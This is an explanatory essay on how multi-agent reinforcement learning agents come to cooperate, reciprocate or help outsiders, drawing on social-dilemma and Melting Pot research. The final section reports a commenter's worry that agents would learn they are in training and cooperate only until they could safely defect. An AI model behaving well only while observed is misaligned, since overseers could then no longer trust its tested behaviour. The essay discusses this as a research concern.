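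Malenfant and Richards also varied the rewards for these agents. Giving them a point for dropping the key after using it made success rise faster, though the agents still struggled. Penalizing them for holding on to the key made them avoid the key. With only the individual reward, the agents never opened both doors. With only the collective reward, success was much lower than with both rewards. The individual reward probably helped because it gave agents a reason to learn what the key was for.

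The policy gradient agents' success still varied a lot. The researchers traced this to the collective reward, which depends on a partner whose policy keeps changing. They derived an additional gradient term that accounts for the partner's learning, and a simpler "self-correction" that uses only the agent's own policy. In longer runs of 26,000 episodes, all the policy gradient agents reached fairly high success (on a plot whose axis is marked up to 60%), and those with self-correction were the most consistent. The term requires the program to know which part of the reward is collective. Its derivation also assumes an episode in which both doors opened, so the term can help agents keep giving once they have discovered it, but can't help them discover it.

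These experiments used two agents in a tiny world, and the researchers could not fully explain why the PPO methods failed. But the experiments show that algorithms designed for credit assignment can eliminate helpful behaviour that carries no penalty and would increase everyone's reward.

### Finding out why agents don't tank

If trained agents don't tank, the reason may be that tanking doesn't increase their reward, that they never discovered it, or that they discovered it but stopped because the learning method gave it too little credit. Three tests can distinguish these explanations.

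| Test | Tanking doesn't pay | Never found | Found, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot how often the guard tanks during training | Falls or stays low | Stays near zero throughout | Starts or rises above zero, then falls |
| Script the guard to tank, retrain its team-mates, and compare the guard's training reward with what it earns by hanging back | No higher | Higher | Higher |
| Start from a guard that already tanks, with team-mates trained to use it, and continue normal training | Tanking fades | Tanking lasts | Tanking fades |

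The training curve alone may not show why tanking appears early and then declines. Tanking may not increase the guard's reward, or it may do so but get too little credit during training. The capture-the-flag agents learned to follow the flag carrier and then stopped, which could be an example of either. Scripting the guard to tank can show whether tanking increases its reward, provided its team-mates have time to adapt. Without that time, an archer trained beside a guard that always hung back would keep running away, and the test would measure only how much tanking helps an archer that does so. The test should also use the same blend of individual and shared reward as the original training, since tanking can help the team without increasing the guard's reward.

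The third test shows whether the learning method can maintain the behaviour. If tanking raises the team's reward but fades during training, the designer can repeat the test with another method, such as a plain policy gradient in place of QMIX. If tanking lasts, the designer should work on exploration, for example by first training the archer beside a scripted guard or by adding a temporary bonus for tanking. The designer has to remove the bonus before counting sacrifices, since tanking for a bonus can be mutual benefit rather than sacrifice.

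## Training agents whose interests conflict

Agents trained in a common-payoff game, where team-mates share every reward, can become very good at cooperating without learning anything about conflict. They never have to choose between their own score and a partner's, and they never meet a partner that takes their help and gives nothing back. A guard trained this way might keep taking damage for an archer that never helps it, at least until further training on a separate reward removed the habit.

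*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) gives a similar reason for not training agents that always cooperate. People and other agents will sometimes defect, or take the selfish option, and nobody can guarantee how agents that have only seen cooperation will respond.

### The payoffs of a dilemma

Suppose two guards fight side by side and each has its own reward. Either can cover the other's retreat, losing 2 points to save the other 4. The table shows one guard's reward for each of the four outcomes, labeled with the letters game theorists use.

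| | Other guard covers | Other guard hangs back |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | 2 (R) | −2 (S) |
| Hang back | 4 (T) | 0 (P) |

*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) defines a social dilemma by R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S. The first three conditions make mutual cooperation the best outcome for the pair, better even than taking turns exploiting each other. If T > R, greed gives a player a reason to defect, because exploiting a cooperator yields a higher reward than cooperating with it. If P > S, fear of being exploited gives a player a reason to defect. Greed alone gives the game of chicken, fear alone gives the stag hunt, and both together give the prisoner's dilemma, which the guards are playing.

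Covering lowers a guard's own reward by 2, whatever the other guard does. Training therefore makes covering less common, as with tanking under individual reward, and the guards end with 0 points each when they could have had 2.

Independent learners often fail to cooperate even when they play many rounds with the same partner, who could respond to defection by withholding help later. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a prisoner's dilemma in which helping cost 0.2 points and gave the partner 1.2. Agents played 100 rounds per episode and could see what both had done in the previous round. Trained separately on their own rewards, they converged to defection and earned nothing.

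Baker recounts that an agent learns to cooperate when trained against a fixed partner that plays tit-for-tat. When two untrained agents learn together, however, neither yet responds to what the other does, so helping brings no help in return and both learn to stop. After that, neither agent receives any help that it could learn to repay.

A designer can remove the dilemma by sharing rewards. Roesch and colleagues add α times the total reward of all players to each player's own reward, and calculate the smallest α at which mutual cooperation becomes stable. For payoffs shifted so that S = 0, it is

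α = (T − R) / (2R − T)

whenever T > R. Adding 2 to each of the guards' payoffs gives T = 6 and R = 4, so α = 1. A guard's own points then count twice and the other guard's count once, which is a weight of ½ on the other guard. This is Hamilton's rule again, because ½ is the cost of covering divided by its benefit.

That α removes greed but not always fear. If P is greater than T − R on the same scale, the game becomes a stag hunt, and agents that expect each other to defect will still defect. Roesch and colleagues tried the method in Cleanup and Harvest, the apple-gathering games that Wang and colleagues used. They set α by hand and saw a clear improvement at α = 100, where another agent's apple counts for 99% as much as one's own. The agents had become almost a common-payoff team, so their cooperation is weak evidence about agents whose interests still conflict.

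### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

Covering a retreat is a single choice in the table above, but in most games it takes a long series of moves. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to account for this. In Roesch and colleagues' summary of the definition, such a game contains critical states, from which one can compare a cooperative policy with a selfish one. The four pairings of these policies produce four returns, and the game is a dilemma if those returns satisfy the inequalities above. The designer builds in the conflict and rewards each agent separately, and training determines which policy each agent adopts. Baker lists the 2017 paper among several in which selfish learners failed to cooperate.

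Edward Hughes and colleagues introduced Cleanup and Harvest in 2018, along with a possible solution taken from behavioural economics. They gave agents a dislike of inequality, based on a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for people. For two agents, it changes agent i's reward to

uᵢ = rᵢ − e·max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − g·max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where e is the strength of envy, which applies when the other agent has more, and g is the strength of guilt, which applies when agent i has more.

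In the guards' dilemma, a guard that exploits the other ends up 6 points ahead. Guilt lowers the exploiter's reward from 4 to 4 − 6g, which is worse than cooperating if g is above ⅓. Envy lowers the exploited guard's reward from −2 to −2 − 6e, which makes fear of being exploited a stronger reason to defect. Inequality aversion can therefore turn this prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but the guards still have to learn to trust each other. Hughes and colleagues built envy and guilt into agents that had to learn for themselves how to clean a river or leave apples to regrow, and reported that inequality aversion improved cooperation.

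Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others with concern for fairness. Their agents train on

u = (αRₛ^ρ + (1 − α)Rₒ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Rₛ is the agent's own return, Rₒ is the other agent's, α is now the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values favour equal returns.

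Suppose α = 0.3 and two agents can collect eight apples between them. At ρ = 1, an agent values an equal split at 4 and giving its partner all eight apples at 5.6, so it prefers to keep none. At ρ = 0.2, which Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup, the equal split is still worth 4 but giving everything away is worth only about 1.3, so the agent prefers to share equally.

Pairs of agents trained in a version of Cleanup where attempts to clean failed half the time, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes for each method. The score for evenness of cleaning ranges from 0, when one agent did all the work, to 1, when both did the same amount.

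| Training reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per step | Evenness of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own apples | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Average of both agents' apples | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Own apples with inequality aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

The agents in the second row shared their reward completely, so they had no conflict of interest. They still collected far fewer apples than the agents in the last row, which means they failed to learn the behaviour that would have earned them the most reward. Fairness probably helped by giving both agents a reason to clean, much as the remedies for lazy agents do. Part of the improvement therefore did not come from resolving a conflict.

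The comparison is small, and Wei and colleagues had searched for settings of α and ρ that worked well. In Harvest, they trained every method from one shared random seed. The combined reward again came first (0.72 per step, against 0.58 for the shared average, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequality aversion). Altruism stopped the overpicking, while fairness mattered less because even selfish agents ended up with nearly equal scores as they stripped the orchard bare.

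### When repaying help is worth it

None of these methods protects a generous agent from a selfish partner. In nature, reciprocity can. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that natural selection can favour helping unrelated animals if they are likely to return the help. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament of submitted programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won. Reciprocal help counts as mutual benefit.

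An agent's discount factor γ determines how much it values future help. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out how high γ must be for cooperation to be stable among agents that learn from their own rewards. In their basic game, an agent that helps loses c and its partner gains b, and each agent remembers only the previous round.

One stable strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players did the same thing last round and defects if they did different things. Suppose both players use it and one defects once. The defector saves c in that round. In the next round both defect, so it misses the b − c it would have earned from mutual cooperation, and in the round after that they cooperate again. Defecting is a net loss if γ(b − c) > c, or

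γ > c / (b − c)

Another strategy, grim trigger, defects forever after a single defection and needs only γ > c/b to sustain cooperation. But agents try random actions while they learn, and one random defection ends cooperation for good. Geng and colleagues found that their agents reliably learned win-stay, lose-shift instead.

In the guards' dilemma, b is 4 and c is 2, so win-stay, lose-shift would need γ to be above 1, which is impossible. If a guard lost only 1 point by covering, any γ above ⅓ would be enough. A designer who wants the guards to be both cooperative and forgiving may therefore have to reduce the points they lose by helping, as well as make them patient.

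Tit-for-tat is not stable among these learners. If γ is above c/b, the best response to a tit-for-tat player is to always cooperate, so that player's partner stops retaliating. If γ is lower, the best response is to always defect. An agent that learns to always cooperate can be exploited, but this does no harm until it meets a selfish partner.

Geng and colleagues derived similar conditions for other mechanisms of cooperation. The last column uses the values from their simulations, where c = 1 and b = 5 unless the table lists other values.

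| What makes cooperation pay later | Stable behaviour | Condition | In the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the same partner again | Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | γ above 0.25 |
| A reputation that others see with probability q | Help partners with a good reputation | γq > c/b | γ above 0.22 at q = 0.9 |
| An environment where helping is worth b₁, falling to b₂ after any defection | Always help | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) | γ above 0.33 for b₁ = 5 and b₂ = 2 |
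| A group of k whose contributions grow by a factor r₁, which can fall to r₂ after defections | Always contribute | k < r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂) | Groups of up to 4 for r₁ = 2.8 and r₂ = 1.2 |

The third row is unusual because the agents cooperate without tracking what their partners did. Each agent helps because defecting would damage an environment that it also depends on.

Agents may not find a strategy even if it is stable. Defecting against everyone is also stable in the repeated game, and the simulated agents started out defecting. They switched to cooperation by chance, because they learned from small samples of experience that made their estimates noisy enough. In a stag hunt, agents that learned from larger samples kept defecting for longer. These simulations used γ = 0.999, far above the first three thresholds, so they don't show whether cooperation breaks down exactly where the formulas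 predict.

Geng and colleagues also found cooperation that could easily be mistaken for altruism. In a single-round game where defecting always earns more reward, two Q-learners that start with high enough value estimates can settle into cooperating most of the time. This happens only if they choose random actions with a probability below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.29 when b is 2 and c is 1. The agents lower their own training reward and help each other, so they pass the training-reward test. But they cooperate because they have explored too little to learn that defecting earns more.

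### Getting learners to reciprocate

An ordinary learner treats its partner's policy as fixed, so it overlooks the chance to change that policy. Suppose one guard's probability of covering is higher by x after the other has covered it than after the other has hung back. The other guard then loses 2 points by covering and gains 4γx on average in the next round. At γ = 0.9, covering is worthwhile if x is above about 0.56. A guard that responded this strongly would teach its partner to cover, but ordinary training doesn't credit it for doing so.

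Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, adds that credit. With V₁ and V₂ as the two agents' expected returns and θ₁ and θ₂ as their parameters, agent 1 follows the gradient of

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂))

with respect to θ₁. The second argument is agent 2's policy after its next learning step, and η is the size of that step. Agent 1 therefore prefers policies that make its partner learn something useful to agent 1.

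Some methods give an agent a model of how its partner learns, and reciprocity can emerge without a reward for reciprocating. Baker says these methods have found cooperative and reciprocal strategies, but expects them to require too much computation for large networks or many agents because they need second derivatives. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists later versions that aim to converge reliably and to remove an inconsistency in how agents model each other. These methods don't require an agent to care about its partner, and an agent that can shape its partner's learning could use that ability to exploit the partner.

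Kong and colleagues let agents influence each other by giving away part of their reward. The share a partner receives depends on how much better its action was for the giver than the giver expected. The calculation resembles COMA's, but it measures a partner's effect on the agent instead of the agent's effect on its team. Suppose being covered is worth 4 points to a guard, and the guard expects its partner to cover it a quarter of the time, for an expected value of 1 point. If the partner covers it, the guard gives away (4 − 1)/4, or 75%, of its reward. If the partner hangs back, the guard gives it nothing.

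In a mathematical analysis of two-player games, agents using this rule always cooperated in the stag hunt and cooperated more than half the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may be incomplete because agents give less as their partners become more predictable. A guard that is certain its partner will cover it gives nothing in return, so the partner loses its reason to do so. The designer specified whom to reward and by how much, so the gifts are not evidence that the agents learned generosity.

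Baker, who had also led the hide-and-seek work, used a method with less built in. In each training episode, the program randomly divided the agents into groups and chose how much each agent's reward depended on the rewards of others in its group. Each agent saw only a noisy version of these weights, with its own level of uncertainty, so it often had to judge from its partner's behaviour whether the partner shared its interests. Baker called the method randomised uncertain social preferences (RUSP) and tested the agents without reward sharing or uncertainty.

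The main experiment used the same payoffs as the two guards' game, and each round had a 10% chance of being the last. Under Baker's sampling rules, two agents share no reward in half of the training episodes. In three-quarters of the other episodes, an agent values its partner's reward enough that helping benefits it immediately. Agents therefore encounter plenty of cooperation that they can learn to respond to, whereas selfish training soon eliminates it.

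Across ten runs, selfish agents learned to defect, while RUSP agents learned to cooperate with each other and to defect against a partner that always defected. Nothing in the reward told them to retaliate. Baker then changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

- When both agents saw the same noisy weights with the same uncertainty, they went back to defecting.
- When they saw different noise but had equal uncertainty, they cooperated, but they often went on cooperating with a partner that always defected.
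- When team-mates shared rewards equally and knew it, agents never learned to reciprocate.

The last result is directly relevant to team games because designers usually train teams on rewards that are certain to be shared equally. It supports the worry that a fully shared reward teaches agents to help but not when to stop helping.

Self-interest could explain why RUSP agents cooperated in the test even though they no longer shared rewards. A selfish agent also benefits from cooperating with a partner that retaliates, so the results are not evidence that the agents still cared about their partners. Economists showed something similar for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1982. Rational players who know when the game will end should defect throughout, but they will often cooperate if they suspect that the other player might prefer cooperation.

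### Who meets whom

Reciprocity depends on agents meeting again, or at least learning how others have behaved. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 agents on networks where each could play the prisoner's dilemma only with its neighbours. Helping gave a partner five times what the helper gave up. Each agent trained its own neural network by Q-learning and saw its opponent's last action. They generated 100 networks of each of three types and ran 100,000 rounds on each network.

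Agents defected more in networks with more connections and shorter paths between agents. In networks with random links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded 0.2. In networks where a few agents have many neighbours, mutual defection stayed below 60% of interactions when the average path was longer than three links, and often exceeded 80% when it was shorter than 2.5.

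Son and colleagues explain the effect of extra neighbours through the discount factor, γ. Against a tit-for-tat partner in their game, always cooperating is worth 20 points at γ = 0.99, and always defecting −19.5. The two are equal at γ = 0.2, the same c/b threshold that Geng and colleagues found. An agent with many neighbours seldom plays the same strategy twice in a row, which has a similar effect to lowering γ. Short paths between agents also let defection spread faster. Geng and colleagues likewise found that cooperation emerged sooner in sparser networks, though they attribute this to noisier learning.

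This creates a problem for a designer who follows the 2022 proposal, because mixing a large pool of agents at random would expose them to many kinds of partner but also make reciprocity harder to learn.

In experiments by Son and colleagues, letting agents choose their partners helped cooperation unless the agents could identify each other. When agents saw a partner's identity and only its last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions. A defector only had to learn which individual to exploit, while a cooperator had to learn to resist every agent that chose it. Showing agents each partner's last five or ten actions raised mutual cooperation above 50%.

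Baker's agents needed identities to form reputations. Three agents took turns playing in pairs while the other watched. After watching a stranger that always defected or always cooperated, a RUSP agent usually responded in kind when they first met. Neither selfish agents nor agents trained without uncertainty learned to do this. Baker gave each agent a new random identity in every episode, while agents in the study by Son and colleagues had permanent identities. That may explain the different results, because an agent can't learn to exploit an individual whose identity keeps changing.

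Reputations remained unreliable, however. In a harder test, a RUSP agent first played a cooperative partner, then watched that partner play a defector, and finally played both. It cooperated more with the cooperative partner than with the defector, but the difference was at most 60 percentage points in the best runs. The agent also needed frequent practice against older versions of itself.

### Teams inside a dilemma

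A designer might hope to get around these difficulties by dividing a population into teams that share rewards. A simple calculation shows when that would help outsiders. Suppose k agents can each pay c into a common fund, which multiplies the money by r and divides it equally among all k. An agent that pays in loses c and gets back rc/k, so a selfish agent pays only if r is greater than k. If it belongs to a team of n that shares everything equally, the team gets back nrc/k, so paying is worthwhile if

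n > k / r

With ten agents and r = 2, a team of six would contribute to the fund, which would also benefit the other four agents. A team of four would contribute nothing. If an agent instead helps one outsider at a time and gets nothing back, helping is not worthwhile for a team of any size. Teams in a dilemma therefore help outsiders only to the extent that helping also benefits the team.

Li and colleagues created a conflict between individual and team interests in StarCraft. A team of ten units fought eleven enemies, and each unit earned a reward for the damage it did and a penalty for dying. A unit that drew enemy fire so that others could do the damage would risk that penalty. Their method trains mainly on the team's objective but adjusts each update to account for individual rewards. It won 92.64% of battles, more than training on only individual rewards or only the team's objective.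 The researchers measured victories but not individual losses, so we don't know whether any unit sacrificed itself.

Teams can also reward members for doing jobs that are otherwise unrewarding. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) simulated a group in which each agent learned which role brought it the most reward. A table of social norms specified how much agents in one role had to reward or punish those in another. The program repeatedly altered the table and kept changes that raised the group's average reward, with a small penalty for complicated norms.

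The norms that evolved made agents pay others to take necessary but low-earning roles. These groups earned more than groups of selfish agents or groups of altruists. A guard paid by its archers would absorb attacks for the money, which is mutual benefit and requires no altruism. Yaman and colleagues describe the process as selection between cultural groups, but they simulated one group at a time, so groups never competed directly. The agents also had no choice about whether to enforce the norms, so the model leaves out the temptation to let others pay.

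Baker tested whether agents would form teams on their own. In a game called Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chose another agent or sat out. Two agents that chose each other earned 2 points each. If a choice was one-sided, the agent that made it lost 2 and the agent it chose gained 1. An agent that left its partner to pair with a third agent could therefore earn 3 points while the old partner lost 2. Selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing. RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted most of the episode, though the pairs were more stable because training had sorted the agents into groups that shared rewards.

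In Oasis, another of Baker's games, such a team can harm an outsider. Three agents had to eat to survive and could attack each other, but there was only enough food for two. An agent earned 1 point for each step it stayed alive, lost 100 for dying, and returned 100 steps after its death. Selfish agents all died often, at about the same rate. RUSP agents died less and earned more on average, but in some runs a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode because the other two had formed a coalition and mostly kept it away from the food. When Baker assigned two of the agents to a fixed team from the start, they controlled the food even more consistently.

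## Testing whether the behaviour extends beyond the team

A guard might tank in training out of habit, to earn reward, or out of concern for the archer. Researchers have to observe it outside training to tell which.

Training rewards an agent only for what it does in training situations, so it doesn't establish whether the behaviour extends beyond the team. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains skilful in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designer intended. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin lay at the far end of every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. In the guard's battles, saving the archer likewise coincides with earning points and walking towards the nearest enemy.

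### Four changes to the battle

A researcher can separate the three explanations by changing the battle and counting how often the guard still tanks. Training has to stop first, or the guard will adapt to the new battle and the results will show what it learned during the test.

One change is to raise the guard's points for surviving and leave everything else the same. In the original battle, the guard gives up 2 points for surviving, and the archer gains 4. Under an equal split, a reward-seeking guard stops tanking once its survival is worth more than 4 points. For a guard that cares about the archer, the limit depends on how much it cares. If it values the archer's points half as much as its own, it stops above 2, and if it values them twice as much, it stops above 8. A guard acting from habit keeps tanking however many points its survival is worth.

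A designer may not want a guard that helps no matter how much it loses. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, warn that maximising total welfare could require a healthy person to give a stranger a kidney. They propose adding up the logarithms of the agents' payoffs, so that a loss counts for more when the agent bearing it has little. In the dilemma of the two guards, an ordinary weighted sum needed a weight of ½ on the other guard to make mutual covering stable. If we add 4 to every payoff so that the logarithms can be taken, their formula gives a weight of log(8/6) ÷ log(6/2), or about 0.26, though this figure depends on the number added. To test an agent with this kind of concern, the researcher would have to vary how much each guard already has as well as how much it loses by helping.

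The cost test cannot identify a guard that values the archer's points exactly as much as its own, because under an equal split it stops helping at the same point as a reward-seeker. The researcher therefore also needs to stop sharing the reward, and the guard must be able to tell when this happens. OpenAI briefly let its agents observe the team-spirit value τ, which would make this possible. But if the researcher trains the guard at every value of τ, training will discourage tanking at low values and may remove any concern for the archer. It would be better to train only at values where tanking increases the guard's reward, such as 0.7 to 1, and then test at 0. To check that the guard uses τ, the researcher can include a small favour that increases its reward only above 0.85 and see whether the guard withholds it below that.

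The researcher can also replace the archer with a stranger, a former opponent or a human. Another option is to make tanking useless by putting the archer behind a wall that no enemy can cross.

| Change | Learned habit | Reward-seeking | Concern for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping costs more | Keeps helping | Stops when helping lowers its training reward | Stops at a price that depends on how much it cares |
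| Reward no longer shared | Keeps helping | Stops, if it can tell | Keeps helping |
| Partner is a stranger | Helps if the stranger looks like a team-mate | Helps only if this raises its own reward | Helps if its concern includes strangers |
| Partner is a former opponent | Probably attacks, as in training | Helps only if this raises its own reward | Helps if its concern includes opponents |
| Partner is a human | Unreliable, because humans move differently | Helps only if this raises its own reward | Helps if its concern includes humans and it can see what they need |
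| Helping is useless | Keeps going through the motions | Stops | Stops |

Of the three, only concern predicts that the guard will keep helping when the reward is no longer shared and stop when helping is useless. But a detailed habit, such as stepping forward whenever a friendly unit is in danger, could produce the same result. A guard with that habit would ignore an archer behind a wall and protect one whose points it doesn't share. To rule out such a habit, the researcher needs a battle in which stepping forward won't save the archer but an unfamiliar action, such as opening a gate, will.

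### Strangers in Melting Pot

The best-known tests with unfamiliar partners come from Melting Pot, a collection of games for evaluating agents that learn together, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). Researchers train a group of agents on a game for as long as they like, then put members of the group into the same game with a "background population" of other trained agents that the group has never met. The agents being tested cannot learn during this stage.

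In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the strangers, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few newcomers join. In visitor mode, the strangers are the majority, and the tested agents may have to follow unfamiliar conventions. A third mode fills every place with copies of one policy, which reveals agents that do well only because others do a different job.

Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on 21 games and tested them in over 80 scenarios. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each on all players' average reward, which corresponds to τ = 1. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. In a stag hunt, two of the prosocial types did about as well as their selfish versions during training but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In *Clean Up*, where somebody has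 to clean the river, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

These scores count only the tested agents' points, so an agent that gives up points to help a stranger scores lower. What the strangers earned matters more for judging altruism. Leibo and colleagues measured this in scenarios where strangers were not outnumbered, excluding games where one side's gain is the other's loss. On average, strangers earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The main exceptions were cooking and chemistry games that the prosocial agents had failed to learn.

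This is the closest that experiments with learning agents come to showing that shared reward produces help for outsiders. It doesn't establish that the agents cared about outsiders, because a habit of cooperating would have the same effect. The prosocial agents had met only players whose rewards they shared, and they had no information that this wasn't true of the strangers.

Later work enlarged the tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes their purpose as measuring social generalisation, or how well agents cope with new social situations involving both familiar and unfamiliar individuals. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2023 contest that used four of the games. Of the 23 teams that reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios they had not seen, 8 beat the best earlier baseline.

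However, a high score did not require much cooperation. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to estimate each entry's social abilities from its results in scenarios that did or did not require them. The top entries did especially well in scenarios that required none of these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The winning entry used a policy hand-written for the particular games. Tešić and colleagues caution that their estimates for some abilities are imprecise because few scenarios tested them.

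The most recent follow-up replaced the small networks with agents built on a language model. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a 2024 text-based contest in which agents haggled over fruit, organised strikes and negotiated an alliance between villages. All 25 teams used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote their own code around it. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), the average was 0.426. Only five entries did significantly better than a simple agent designed to act rationally. Several participants found that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, which suggests that these participants had fitted their code to those scenarios.

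Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so we can learn little about current systems from these scores. The design also limits the conclusions. Smith and colleagues chose scenarios in which agents could reach their own goals only by finding gains for everyone, so a completely selfish agent with good judgement could succeed.

### Inferring an agent's level of altruism

A researcher could infer what agents value by observing ordinary play instead of designing separate tests, but different values can produce the same behaviour. A guard that steps in front of an archer may value the archer's points, or it may only value being close to enemies. If the researcher sees the guard with only one archer, both explanations fit everything it does.

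Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, address this by observing agents in several groups. They assume that each agent i in a group of n acts on

Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) Σ rₖ

where rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself, the sum covers what the other members want for themselves, and λᵢ is its level of altruism. An agent with λ = 0 ignores the others, one with λ = 1 gives their average welfare as much weight as its own, and one with a negative λ tries to harm them.

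Changing an agent's group helps reveal its altruism because partners want different things. A guard that enjoys fighting will step forward beside any partner. One that values its partner's welfare will step forward for an archer that needs time to shoot, but stay back for a scout that wants to slip past unnoticed. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that in their model, observing each agent in two groups that behave differently enough reveals its exact level of altruism. The proof assumes that agents pursue their aims almost optimally, with some randomness.

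With limited data, the researchers estimate which policies could have produced the observed play, and then which values would make those policies nearly optimal. They tested this on randomly generated three-player games with 512 situations, using 200 recorded games and altruism levels between −5 and 5. They measured mean squared error, scaled so that random guessing scores 1. The best method had an error of 0.024 when given play from four different groups and 0.352 when given the same amount of play from one group. Two existing methods, which used only one group, scored 0.855 and 3.313.

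If random guessing means picking any level in the range with equal probability, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical mistake of about 0.6 on the original scale. That is accurate enough to tell a strong altruist from an enemy, but perhaps not a selfish agent from one that cares moderately about others.

In a second experiment, three simulated chefs, whose attitudes to each other ranged from indifferent to slightly hostile, worked in pairs in a small kitchen. The method used their play to infer what each chef wanted, and the researchers used this to build a partner with any level of altruism they chose. This partner's behaviour closely matched that of one built with the true values. With an older method, which confused the chefs' own wants with their attitudes to each other, making the partner more "altruistic" did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse.

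The model assumes that each agent has a single level of altruism towards everybody, so it would misdescribe an agent that is devoted to its team and hostile to everyone else. A researcher could instead fit separate levels for team-mates and outsiders. The model also assumes that an agent's reward is its motive. A reward-seeking guard trained on an equal split would therefore appear to have λ = 1 while the sharing lasts, so the observations should come from games where the guard can tell that the sharing has ended.

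### Loyalty to one's own side

Training in competing teams may produce this difference between team-mates and outsiders. In 2007, the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles argued that human altruism and hostility to outsiders may have evolved together through war. In their simulations, people could be altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and hostile or tolerant towards other groups. Hostile altruists risked their lives fighting for their group, and groups with many of them tended to win. Neither trait was likely to spread alone, since altruists lost out to selfish members of their own group and hostile people gave up the benefits of trade. The populations were usually either selfish, tolerant and mostly at peace, or altruistic, hostile and often at war.

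A simulation like this shows that war could have favoured altruism, but not that it did. It still points to a risk in relying on selection between groups, because a contest between teams rewards harming the other team as well as helping one's own.

The evidence from learning agents is limited. OpenAI Five was rewarded directly for hurting opponents, and pairs of agents in Baker's Oasis game kept a third from eating. In both cases hostility increased the agents' reward, so we don't know whether it would have continued without that incentive. The prosocial agents in Melting Pot did help strangers, but the researchers didn't train any agents this way in purely competitive games. A direct test would train two groups of agents with the same shared reward, one in rival teams and the other against enemies that don't learn. Both groups would then meet a stranger in need when no points were at stake.

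One reply is that a designer can keep changing the teams, so that opponents later become team-mates. The effect depends on whether the teams change within an episode or only between episodes. Suppose an agent earns 1 point by wounding a rival, and the rival has a probability p of joining its team for the next battle of the same episode, where an unhurt team-mate is worth 4 points more to the agent than a wounded one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, wounding the rival lowers the agent's expected return if 3.6p > 1, so the agent should learn not to do it when p is above about 0.28. If teams change only between episodes, the rival has healed by the time it joins the team, and the agent loses nothing by having wounded it.

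Changing an agent's team-mates might widen its habit of helping or its concern for others, since an agent with many different team-mates can't learn to help just one. But if team-mates always wear the same colour, it can learn to help that colour. The designer could hide the colours for part of each game, so that anyone might turn out to be a team-mate. Baker's results give some reason to expect this to change behaviour, because his agents learned to reciprocate only when they were unsure who shared their interests. However, they learned to return help, which is different from caring about strangers.

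### Objections to the 2022 proposal

In the 2022 thread, the second commenter mainly worried that agents would learn to cooperate only as a means to their own reward. A designer could look for such agents by giving them chances to cheat during training. The commenter said this would work until the agents realised they were in training. They would then be playing against the designer, and would cooperate until they could safely stop.

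The proposer replied that the agents needed to acquire good enough values before they reached that point, after which their values would be "frozen in place". A small network trained from scratch might do this, learning to help others long before it could understand what training is. But an agent built on a language model learns about training and tests from text before it plays its first team game.

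The proposer also replied that a trained agent does not necessarily want reward, because training builds up rules of thumb, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and a fondness for big eyes. This persuaded the second commenter enough to call the proposal interesting. The commenter thought any approach would face the remaining problems, such as checking what an agent has learned and whether its concern for simulated agents would extend to humans.

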